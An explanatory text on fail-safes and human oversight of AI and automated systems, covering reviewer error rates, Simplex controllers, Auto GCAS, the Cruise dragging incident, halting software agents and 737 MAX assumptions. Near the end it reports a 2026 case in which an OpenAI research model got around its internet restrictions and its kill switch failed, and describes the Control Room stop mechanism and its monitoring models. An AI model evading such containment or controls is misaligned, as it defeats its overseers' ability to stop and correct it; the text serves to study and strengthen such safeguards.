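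Detecting when a system needs to enter a safe state is often the hard part of building a fail-safe. A car designed only for motorways, in daylight and good weather, can check its position by satellite and look for fog with a camera. But if a learned model interprets the camera images, it will make some mistakes, and the car may keep driving in conditions it was not designed for. Similarly, a monitor based on confidence scores won't catch an app that misidentifies a rash with high confidence. The builder therefore has to estimate what share of dangerous failures would trigger the fail-safe, then check whether the rate of the remaining failures is tolerable.

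### Whether a person could correct the error in time

A reviewer can put a machine's errors right, but can also overturn answers that were correct. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Adding the errors that get past the reviewer to those that the reviewer introduces gives a joint error rate of the same form as the miss rate for the Moscow scans:

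*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the app's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The app is not always wrong when a clinician disagrees, but 4 per cent is a plausible value to try for *e*. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 400 errors. The reviewer corrects 200 of them but overturns 288 of the 9,600 correct outputs. That leaves 488 errors, a rate of 4.88 per cent, which is worse than the machine's 4 per cent alone.

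For a reviewer to help, the errors corrected must outnumber the answers spoiled, so *e* × *d* must exceed (1 − *e*) × *f*. Rearranged, this is

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the machine's error rate is 4 per cent, the right-hand side is 24. A reviewer who catches half of the errors then lowers the overall error rate only if they overturn fewer than one in 48 correct answers. If the machine's error rate falls to 1 per cent, the right-hand side rises to 99 and the limit becomes about one in 200. A reviewer who lowers the overall error rate today can therefore raise it after a software update makes the machine more accurate, even if they work exactly as before.

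The formula assigns no value to noticing a wrong answer if the reviewer replaces it with another wrong one, and it leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

People sometimes override good advice from an AI. In an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring of Purdue University described two experiments. In the first, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95 per cent confident. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. In the second, more than 225 radiologists used an AI that read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but having it made no difference to their accuracy on average.

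The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly when it was confident that a patient did not have the condition. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate.

A popular compromise is to have a monitor send only doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the monitor picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain 300 of the machine's 400 errors. If the reviewer corrects errors and spoils correct answers at the same rates as before, 150 errors are corrected and 21 correct answers are spoiled. That leaves 271 errors, or 2.71 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the machine alone and 4.88 per cent when the reviewer checks everything. But Moehring's radiologists did worse with the AI's help on doubtful cases. It may be better to pass such cases on without the machine's assessment, and the builder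 should measure *d* and *f* on doubtful cases rather than on an ordinary mix.

### What experiments show about people working with AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on whether human-AI pairs do better. This meta-analysis combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

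People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would score higher than about 70 per cent of unassisted people. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better (*g* = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). On the same assumption, the average combination would score lower than about 64 per cent of the results from the better of the two alone.

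Both findings matter here because they apply to different decisions. A hospital that has only radiologists and is thinking of adding AI can be encouraged by the gain. A company that already has a good AI and plans to add a reviewer for safety should pay more attention to the loss. Nobody could have detected such a loss in most of the experiments, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone, and those 171 came from just 54 experiments.

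The loss might also be smaller than it looks. Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of two measured scores gives the benchmark a slight advantage, because luck helps decide which score is higher. This matters most when the person and the AI are closely matched. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the gap shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

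Other limits affect how far the results apply to high-risk systems. The experiments varied greatly, and the pooled figures mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they do not show whether people prevented the worst mistakes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different developer agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading. The researchers call their own checks a "sanity check" and ask for larger independent audits.

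The same three researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, in 370 results that mostly involved older, non-generative AI. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the loss against the better of the two was 0.23. The 2024 result is more relevant to head-scan software, because the 2026 analysis excludes studies without generative AI. In 2024, combinations did worse than the better of the two mainly in decision-making tasks, and they gained when people alone were better than the AI. This is awkward for reviewers, because the case for buying a system is usually that it outperforms people.

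When a person and an AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, combinations did better both against people alone (*p* = 0.005) and against the better of the two (*p* = 0.031). In a hospital, the software might measure the volume of a bleed while the radiologist decides what caused it, so that neither second-guesses the other. Dividing the work avoids wrongful overturning, but nobody catches the machine's errors in its own part of the job, so the questions about testing and safe states must be answered separately for that part.

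The evidence for dividing the work between people and AI is still weak. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments and did not randomly assign whether the work was divided, so tasks that are easy to divide may simply suit people and AI better. They also tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a result of *p* = 0.031 could easily be due to chance. They call for controlled experiments to test whether dividing the work helps.

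### Keeping a person when average accuracy falls

A reviewer can be worth having even if the joint error rate rises, because some errors are far worse than others. In the example with 488 errors, the reviewer corrected 200 of the machine's 400 errors and introduced 288. The reviewer still reduces total harm if the average corrected error would have done more than 1.44 times as much harm as the average introduced error. Suppose that four of the machine's errors would each have killed one person and that the reviewer catches three of them. The pair makes 88 more errors than the machine alone but prevents three deaths, provided that none of the reviewer's own errors is fatal.

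This argument depends on people being good at catching catastrophic errors in particular. A grossly wrong dose may be easy to see, but reviewers have little practice in spotting rare errors and may not expect them. The builder needs a separate estimate of *d* for the worst errors, because overall accuracy does not provide it. If engineers can describe the catastrophic error in advance, a fixed rule is usually a better defence than a tired reviewer. Utah's Doctronic pilot, for example, has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances, which work the same way all day.

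Accountability is another reason to keep a person. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a prescription, and a licensing board can discipline a doctor who prescribes carelessly. But accountability does not always require someone to approve each output. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract that authorises Nolla's pilot, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The state also declines to endorse the product. (The contract waives only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the app is also a medical device that needs federal clearance.)

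Making the company liable keeps a doctor from becoming the moral crumple zone for an app they barely control, but it does not catch errors. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent before the Nolla pilot began, objected to staged pilots of this kind because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In Nolla's third stage, roughly nine prescriptions in ten will get no physician review unless something goes wrong. Whether that is a fault depends on *d* and *f*. If physicians overturn too many good prescriptions, continuous review would make patients worse off. Utah's first stage is a chance to find out whether they do.

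The strongest reason is that the system may meet inputs unlike its test data. The rule of three and the joint error formula both use rates from a known mix of cases. The National Academies point out that many systems work in open worlds, where they will meet new objects, vehicles or diseases even within their operating conditions. The system then has to detect the novelty and respond, and its makers have to collect new data and retrain it. A physician may realise that an unfamiliar rash isn't acne, but a model trained to choose among acne treatments may have no way to represent that possibility.

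People can help with this without approving every case. Physicians who review a sample supply the labelled examples that retraining needs, and they can reveal that the error rate has changed. But they need to review about 300 prescriptions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one in 100. If they review 10 per cent of prescriptions, Nolla would have to issue 3,000 in a month for them to reach that number. If it issues 300, they will review 30, and the chance of seeing the fault that month is about 26 per cent.

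### Choosing among five outcomes

The builder answers the questions separately for each hazard. For mild irritation from the acne app, a few hundred test cases without that harm might be enough to let the app act alone. But the app might also treat a skin cancer as a pimple, an error too rare and too serious for testing to show that the risk is low enough. This hazard calls for both a fail-safe and a human team. The app could decline images that show anything unusual, and a physician could review the remaining cases within days, which would still be soon enough to act because the disease develops slowly.

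In the table, a "yes" about a person means the reviewer is likely to prevent more harm than they add, after weighing both kinds of mistake. Using both remedies makes sense only if each catches failures that the other misses. Otherwise, the second adds false alarms or wrongful corrections without catching any more failures. If the chosen remedy still leaves the risk above the tolerable rate, the answer is "do not deploy". The builder can then narrow what the system does, as Nolla did by leaving out oral drugs, and start again from the list of hazards.

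| Can testing bound the failure rate low enough? | Can the system reach a safe state in time? | Could a person correct the error in time? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Act alone | Acne app, for the hazard of mild irritation |
| No | Yes | No | Fail-safe | Car at motorway speed with an unidentified object 100 metres ahead |
| No | No | Yes | Human team | Autopilot in cruising flight, where the aircraft cannot stop but a pilot has time to take over |
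| No | Yes | Yes | Both | Head-scan software that withholds doubtful results, with a radiologist reading every scan |
| No | No | No | Do not deploy | Car with no automatic way to stop safely and nobody awake at the wheel |

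## Building and checking a fail-safe

A builder who decides that a hazard needs a fail-safe must first define the safe state. The fail-safe must then detect when it is needed, switch control away from the system, reach the safe state and allow recovery. A fault at any of these steps can make the others useless. *Planning for Mistakes*, a Carnegie Mellon University lecture (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), treats every learned model as an unreliable component, so safety has to come from the parts around it.

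### From defining the safe state to recovering from it

A safe state should be defined as a condition that someone can check, and it may differ between situations. For a driverless train, "stationary with the brakes on" works on open track but not in a tunnel full of smoke. For an aircraft, the safe state can be "landed on a runway". AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026), a news item from the American aerospace engineers' institute, describes a twin-engine Beechcraft that lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The Autoland system switched itself on, took control and landed the plane. A safe state can also be a reduced service, such as driving more slowly, which engineers call graceful degradation.

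A runtime monitor can detect trouble by watching the system's inputs, its outputs or the results in the physical world. Results are often the best choice because they can be measured without using the model. Kaestner and Vasilescu give the example of a gyroscope that detects when a train takes a bend too fast, whatever the reason for the excessive speed.

The switch needs a route that the failed system can't block. One common device is a watchdog timer, which triggers the fail-safe if the system stops sending a regular signal. This catches a crash or a frozen program, but not a program that keeps signalling while it produces wrong answers.

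A system needs power, working sensors and enough room or time to reach its safe state, so the original fault must not remove any of them. In 1997, according to Kaestner and Vasilescu, invalid data in a database on the warship USS Yorktown caused a division by zero that crashed the ship's entire network and left the ship unable to move for three hours. Because the whole network crashed, a backup controller on it would not have helped.

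Recovery can cause a new failure. OpenAI described an outage of about 30 minutes that began when a protective circuit breaker was released. The breaker had paused some scheduling, but other software had kept queuing changes to computing capacity based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. A safer restart discards old instructions, checks the current state and resumes work in stages.

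### A simple controller behind a learned one

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), a complex controller runs the system, a simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used the control laws of the older 747. Kaestner and Vasilescu teach a similar design called doer-checker. In their example, a neural network steers a car without accounting for a slippery patch of road. A simpler checker detects that the car is leaving its lane and substitutes a safe steering command.

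The hard part is deciding when to switch. The decision module has to act while the simple controller can still succeed, even if the complex one does the worst possible thing before the next check. Take a warehouse robot heading for a wall at speed *v*. It can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *a*, and the module checks it every *T* seconds. In the worst case, it accelerates towards the wall for the whole interval and only then brakes. The module may therefore leave the learned controller in charge only if the distance to the wall is greater than

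*vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*a*).

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the third is the braking distance from the higher speed. At 3 metres per second, with *A* = 1, *a* = 2 and a check every tenth of a second, the limit is 2.71 metres. The braking distance from the robot's current speed is 2.25 metres, so a module that used that figure could switch almost half a metre too late. Checking every half second would raise the limit to 4.69 metres, so the robot would have to stay further from every wall.

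For more complicated machines, engineers compute a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always reach safety. They often find it with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the simple controller always reduces. A machine that starts inside a boundary of constant "energy" therefore stays inside it while the simple controller is running.

Simplex suits AI because its safety proof doesn't depend on the neural network, so a company can retrain the network without redoing the proof. But the proof relies on a physical model and on the sensors. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the limit in the example rises from 2.71 to 5.11 metres, and a module using the old limit will switch too late. Simplex also requires a simple way to do the job well enough to stay safe. Nobody has a simple verified program that can recognise a bleed on a head scan, so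 an AI that reads scans needs another design.

### Hard limits on outputs

A hard limit blocks or trims any output outside a fixed range. Kaestner and Vasilescu's example is a smart toaster with a maximum toasting time and an extra heat sensor, which prevent a fire however badly the model misjudges the bread. Hard limits are simple and dependable because they work without detecting that the model made a mistake.

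Limits don't stop errors within the allowed range. Suppose an insulin pump has a limit of 10 units an hour and the patient needs 2. The limit stops a command for 50 units but allows one for 9. A tighter limit would stop both, but it would also block the correct dose for a patient who needs 9. Engineers can make the limit depend on the patient's weight, but then a wrong weight in the records produces a wrong limit.

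A fail-safe that can move a machine needs limits of its own. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose routing a light aircraft's collision avoidance commands through its existing autopilot. The autopilot moves the controls only at normal rates, whatever commands it receives, so a fault in the avoidance system can't throw the controls to their physical extremes. The fault could still become catastrophic if nothing alerted the pilot in time to intervene, so the pilot needs both an alert and a way to disconnect the system.

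### Withholding an answer

When stopping means giving no answer, the builder has to choose a confidence threshold. A rule published by the engineer C. K. Chow in 1970 does this by comparing costs. If the model's confidence is *c*, the chance of error is 1 − *c*. Answering is worthwhile when (1 − *c*) times the cost of a wrong answer is less than the cost of withholding, or

*c* > 1 − (cost of withholding)/(cost of a wrong answer).

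If a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a delay, the threshold is 98 per cent. The rule works only if the scores are well calibrated. According to the National Academies, calibrating them takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

The National Academies recommend that each learned component also have its own novelty detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. Developers can build one by training several models separately and withholding the answer when the models disagree, since disagreement often means that the training data contained little information about the case. They can also make small changes to the input, such as blurring or tilting an image, and withhold the answer if the prediction changes. This second check can miss wrong predictions that stay the same after such changes, and *Safety* warns that rigorous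 versions can take as much computation as several thousand runs of the model.

Testing a novelty detector is awkward because engineers must supply novelties they already know about. They can keep some kinds of object out of training and measure how many of those objects the detector flags. They can also vary the number of kinds used in training, plot how the detector's accuracy improves, and extrapolate. These tests still assume that future novelties will resemble the objects kept out of training.

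Checking whether the system is within its operating conditions is easier. Engineers collect examples of the ways it could leave them, such as fog, darkness or a side road for a car designed for motorways, and train a classifier to detect these departures. They then choose a setting that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms. But departures are usually rare, so even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans fall outside the operating conditions, and the classifier withholds 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the ordinary scans. It will withhold 590 scans, 495 of them ordinary.

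### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Redundant systems either keep a spare running, ready to take over, or have several units vote. If three units fail independently, each 1 per cent of the time, a majority fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. The calculation is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the failure rate of one unit. But if a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, a majority fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often.

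The risk that a backup will fail along with the main system is greatest when both run identical software. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, its backup navigation unit ran the same program as the main one. The backup failed, the main unit failed in the same way a fraction of a second later, and the rocket broke up. Having different people write the software helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because the same inputs were hard for everyone.

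Kaestner and Vasilescu warn that learned models are rarely independent of each other. Two networks trained on the same scans are likely to have trouble with the same faint bleeds. A different kind of sensor is usually a better check than a second network, because fog that obscures a camera's view may not affect radar.

### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is one of the best-documented fail-safes in service, and it guards against human failure. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of deaths in the F-16 to such crashes. To prevent them, Auto GCAS takes over and pulls the aircraft up. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014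 and moved to the F-35 in 2019.

LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested the system on both jets, divide its operation into four phases. The computer predicts where the aircraft is going and compares possible escape paths with a digital map of the terrain. It warns the pilot when it is about to act. If the threat remains, it flies the escape manoeuvre, which on the F-16 means rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g. Once the terrain is clear, it ends the manoeuvre. In a light-aircraft version, designers can choose whether the system then returns control to the pilot, leaves the autopilot on, or restores the previous arrangement.

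The trigger works on the same principle as the Simplex switch, but its designers want it to wait as long as it safely can. Fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose, and an early pull-up could ruin a mission. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat organisation, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. LeClair and colleagues list three principles for such systems: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. They take their definition of a nuisance from an existing standard for terrain warnings, which describes a nuisance alert as one that is "inappropriate or unnecessary for the particular condition" even though the equipment is working as designed. An activation that creates a risk of collision where none existed is worse than a nuisance and breaks the first principle.

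A harder pull-up allows a later trigger. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 140 metres during a 5 g pull-up but about 550 metres at 2 g, ignoring reaction time and the roll. Autopilots on civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g, but a late trigger may still be possible in a light aircraft, which would lose only about 50 metres in the same dive at 60 metres per second with a 2 g pull-up. Early flight tests also suggest that a choice of several escape paths, including turns, reduces the need for hard pulls. LeClair and colleagues flew an experimental version 53 times, for 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and had few nuisance activations, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Even if there had been no nuisance activations, 61.3 hours of flight would be enough to show only that they happen less than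 about once in 20 hours.

By late 2024, *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. An undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory gives a slightly lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In one save in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the jet out of the dive that followed.

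The counts come from the organisations that built and promoted the system, and they don't include unnecessary activations or the crashes it failed to prevent. They are still unusually direct evidence, because a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But a list of successes can't confirm the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents.

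The success is partly due to how simple the problem is. The ground doesn't move, its shape is on a map, and "don't hit it" is easy to state mathematically. Few AI systems have a hazard as easy to define. Defence Blog, a trade publication, adds that the system works without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

### How much risk is left

Suppose a system fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, or 100 times in 100,000 hours. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of these failures, and its fallback then works 99 per cent of the time. The monitor misses 5 failures. Of the 95 it detects, the fallback fails on about 1. That leaves about 6 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours. In general, if the failure rate is *λ*, the detection rate *c* and the fallback's success rate *r*, the remaining rate is

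*λ*(1 − *c* × *r*).

With the exact figures, this is 100 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95. The formula also tells the builder where to spend money. A perfect fallback would reduce the rate only to 5, while raising the monitor's detection rate to 99 per cent would reduce it to about 2. (A person can serve as the fallback, but then *r* depends on whether they can take over in time.)

False alarms also cause harm. If the monitor raises one every 100 hours, it will raise 1,000 in 100,000 hours. If one in 500 of the resulting stops causes an accident as serious as the original failures, that adds 2 accidents, for a total of about 8. The fail-safe is still clearly worth having. But at one false alarm every two hours, the stops would cause about 100 accidents, and the system would be safer without the fail-safe.

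The sum also assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the system's. Suppose 10 of the 100 failures happen because dirt covers a camera that the monitor also uses, so the monitor misses all 10. It detects 95 per cent of the other 90, or 85.5, and the fallback fails on about 0.9 of those. Adding the 14.5 that the monitor misses gives 15.4 failures instead of 6, before any harm from false alarms. Improving the monitor's software could never bring the number below 10. The builder may not notice this, because a test with simulated faults and a clean camera would still give a detection rate of 95 per cent.

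Staff may also switch the fail-safe off. LeClair and colleagues report that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that produce too many nuisance alerts. If operators turn the example's monitor off a fifth of the time, 20 failures happen with no protection. Even without the dirty camera or any harm from false alarms, the total rises to about 25. A slightly less sensitive monitor that people leave on could easily prevent more accidents.

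Concern about false alarms can also lead designers to delay a fail-safe. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking for this reason.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

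The pull-over was a fail-safe that Cruise had programmed its cars to perform after some collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still in view of one of its cameras.

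The car detected a collision and carried out its fallback manoeuvre, but the manoeuvre was wrong for the situation. Choosing the right one depended on the same perception software that had just lost track of a person. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

Staying still can also be the wrong response. Earlier that year, San Francisco's fire department had complained about driverless cars that stopped and blocked its crews. But a car can brake without knowing what it has hit, whereas it needs good evidence that nobody is underneath or in the way to move off safely. So when the system has just misjudged its surroundings, a fallback that relies less on its perception is usually the better default. A motorway lane may be an exception, and the builder has to work that out in advance.

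### Halting a software agent

Although a software agent has no momentum, stopping one is in some ways harder than stopping a car or a robot arm. A robot arm usually stops doing harm when it stops moving, but an agent may already have sent an email, made a payment or published a password, and these actions keep having effects after it stops. The owner can change the password, but people will still know whatever they used it to read.

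Halting can also leave work half done. If an agent is converting a company's customer records to a new format, stopping it midway may leave a database that neither the old software nor the new can read. Any programs the agent started, or other agents it passed instructions to, may keep running after it stops.

Much of the protection therefore has to be in place before the agent acts. Kaestner and Vasilescu recommend automating only actions that people can undo, or redesigning actions to make them reversible. A deletion can move files to a holding folder for 30 days, and a payment can wait an hour before it leaves the bank. Engineers use database transactions, which either complete in full or leave the data as it was. Kaestner and Vasilescu also advise giving less critical components only the access they need, which limits how much anyone will have to undo.

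An external stop command is still necessary for whatever gets past these measures, but it can also fail. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

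In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central stop for the company's research systems. The system tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh each time. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

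If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. A train's air brakes work on the same principle. An attacker therefore gains nothing by disabling Control Room, but a fault in it can halt a lot of harmless research. That's acceptable in a laboratory, but a hospital relying on a model for urgent work would need a backup before adopting the same rule.

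The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to stop the job. If the monitor took 15 minutes to raise an alert, as it did in September, the halt would account for less than 4 per cent of the total time, so faster detection would help far more than an instant stop. Refusing further output also doesn't cancel commands the agent has already issued, so a program it started earlier could keep running unless something else stops it.

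### Tests a fail-safe must pass

To test these parts, engineers have to make them fail on purpose. *Safety* suggests deliberately feeding wrong predictions into a working system, a practice from software operations called chaos engineering. Tests of a hazardous machine should start in a simulator or on a closed track. The National Academies recommend that a team separate from the designers set the test requirements and collect the data. The tests should cover at least the following:

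1. Put the system in its safe state in every situation on the hazard list, including just after a collision, and check whether anyone could still come to harm.
2. Inject failures and count how many the monitor detects. It takes 59 detections in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it catches at least 95 per cent of failures like those in the test.
3. Present unfamiliar inputs that the designers have not seen, and record how many the monitor lets through.
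4. Disable each sensor, power supply, network and data source that the system and the monitor share, one at a time. Check that the fail-safe still works.
5. Measure the longest time from the start of a failure to the safe state, and compare it with the shortest time in which the failure could do harm.
6. Start the fallback from the worst conditions in which the monitor could trigger it. Showing a success rate of at least 99 per cent takes 299 successes in a row.
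7. Run the system in ordinary use for long enough to count false alarms, and estimate the harm each one does. Log every time someone switches the fail-safe off, and ask why.
8. Crash the monitor, cut its connection and block the stop command. The system should go to its safe state each time.
9. For an agent, issue the stop in the middle of a task, then look for programs still running, half-finished changes and actions that nobody can undo.
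10. Restart from the safe state after a long pause, with old instructions still waiting in the queue.
11. Repeat the affected tests whenever someone retrains the model, replaces a sensor or changes where the system works, since any of these can change how it fails.

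## How human bias enters before release: specification, data, design and testing

Every test of a fail-safe rests on earlier choices, such as which failures to inject and how quickly to assume a person will take over. The people who make these choices usually want the system to succeed, and they know it far better than its users will. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction, so it doesn't cancel out when more people with the same interests check the work. Operators have their own biases, including automation bias, but they have to work with the system others have specified, built and approved.

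### The pilot who reacts in four seconds

Engineers who write a specification have to make assumptions about how the operator will behave, often before any operator has seen the system. It is convenient to assume that a trained person will notice a fault at once and respond correctly, because the fault then looks less serious and needs fewer safeguards.

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX airliner relied on this assumption. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The software involved was conventional flight-control software that followed fixed rules, not AI. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) still treats the crashes as a warning for military AI, which is reasonable because the mistaken assumption was about people.

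The software, called MCAS, read one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. A similar fault preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

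Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", a less severe class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the rating to assumptions the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed. These were that pilots would easily recognise the fault, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, relieve the force on the controls immediately and follow a memorised procedure. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing determined that pilots could react within four seconds.

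Yet in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA. On the accident flights, the first push lasted 9 or 10 seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have interrupted it before the halfway point, but one who took more than 10 would have reacted only after it ended. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

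The fault also occurred on a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right cutout switches, but the nose-down setting remained, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that they later turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

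After the first crash, the FAA estimated the remaining risk by assuming that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. Even so, it predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Yet one of the two Lion Air flights with the fault had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of a crash in two such flights would be about 2 per cent. The FAA had by then reminded pilots of the procedure, which justified some optimism, but the one-in-100 figure was still an assumption.

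The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona did use AI, but its design relied on the same kind of assumption, that the safety driver would always be watching the road. According to Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, the designers chose not to alert the driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and they did not build the car to detect a distracted driver.

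A reviewer can look for this bias by removing from the safety analysis every assumption that a person will respond promptly, then rating the hazards again. If a rating gets worse, it depended on the operator's response, so someone needs to measure how operators actually respond. An average isn't enough, because it can be four seconds even when a tenth of crews take more than 10. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

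### Labels that look more certain than they are

When a system learns from data, the people who collect and label that data determine much of its specification. Labellers tend to see what they expect, and project managers tend to collect data that is cheap to obtain and to want one right answer for each example.

The experts who labelled the Moscow head scans could see the software's results. If those results swayed them, some of the software's mistakes were labelled as correct and were not counted. Hiding the results from labellers prevents this but slows the work.

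Ordinary labelling errors also limit what a test can show. Cummings cites a study of ten widely used datasets that found an average error rate of 3.4 per cent. At that rate, a perfect model would appear to make 34 mistakes on a test set of 1,000 images, and a model that had learned the labellers' habits might score better. Testers would have to recheck the labels before they could use such a set to show a failure rate of one in 1,000.

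Disagreement between labellers is harder to deal with. Suppose two of three radiologists see a bleed and the third does not. Developers commonly take the majority answer and discard the dissent as noise, so the model trains on the scan as if all three had agreed. Sometimes the third radiologist was careless, and the majority vote removes a mistake. But the scan may be ambiguous, and a fail-safe should withhold the model's answer on ambiguous scans. The discarded dissent would have helped developers build that fail-safe.

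Keeping every labeller's answer need not make a model less accurate. In a 2022 study, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and two colleagues trained models to predict each labeller's answer separately. Across seven tasks, these models matched or outperformed models trained on the majority answer, and their uncertainty reflected human disagreement more closely. The tasks involved subjective judgements about text, such as whether a comment was abusive, so the result may not carry over to medical images.

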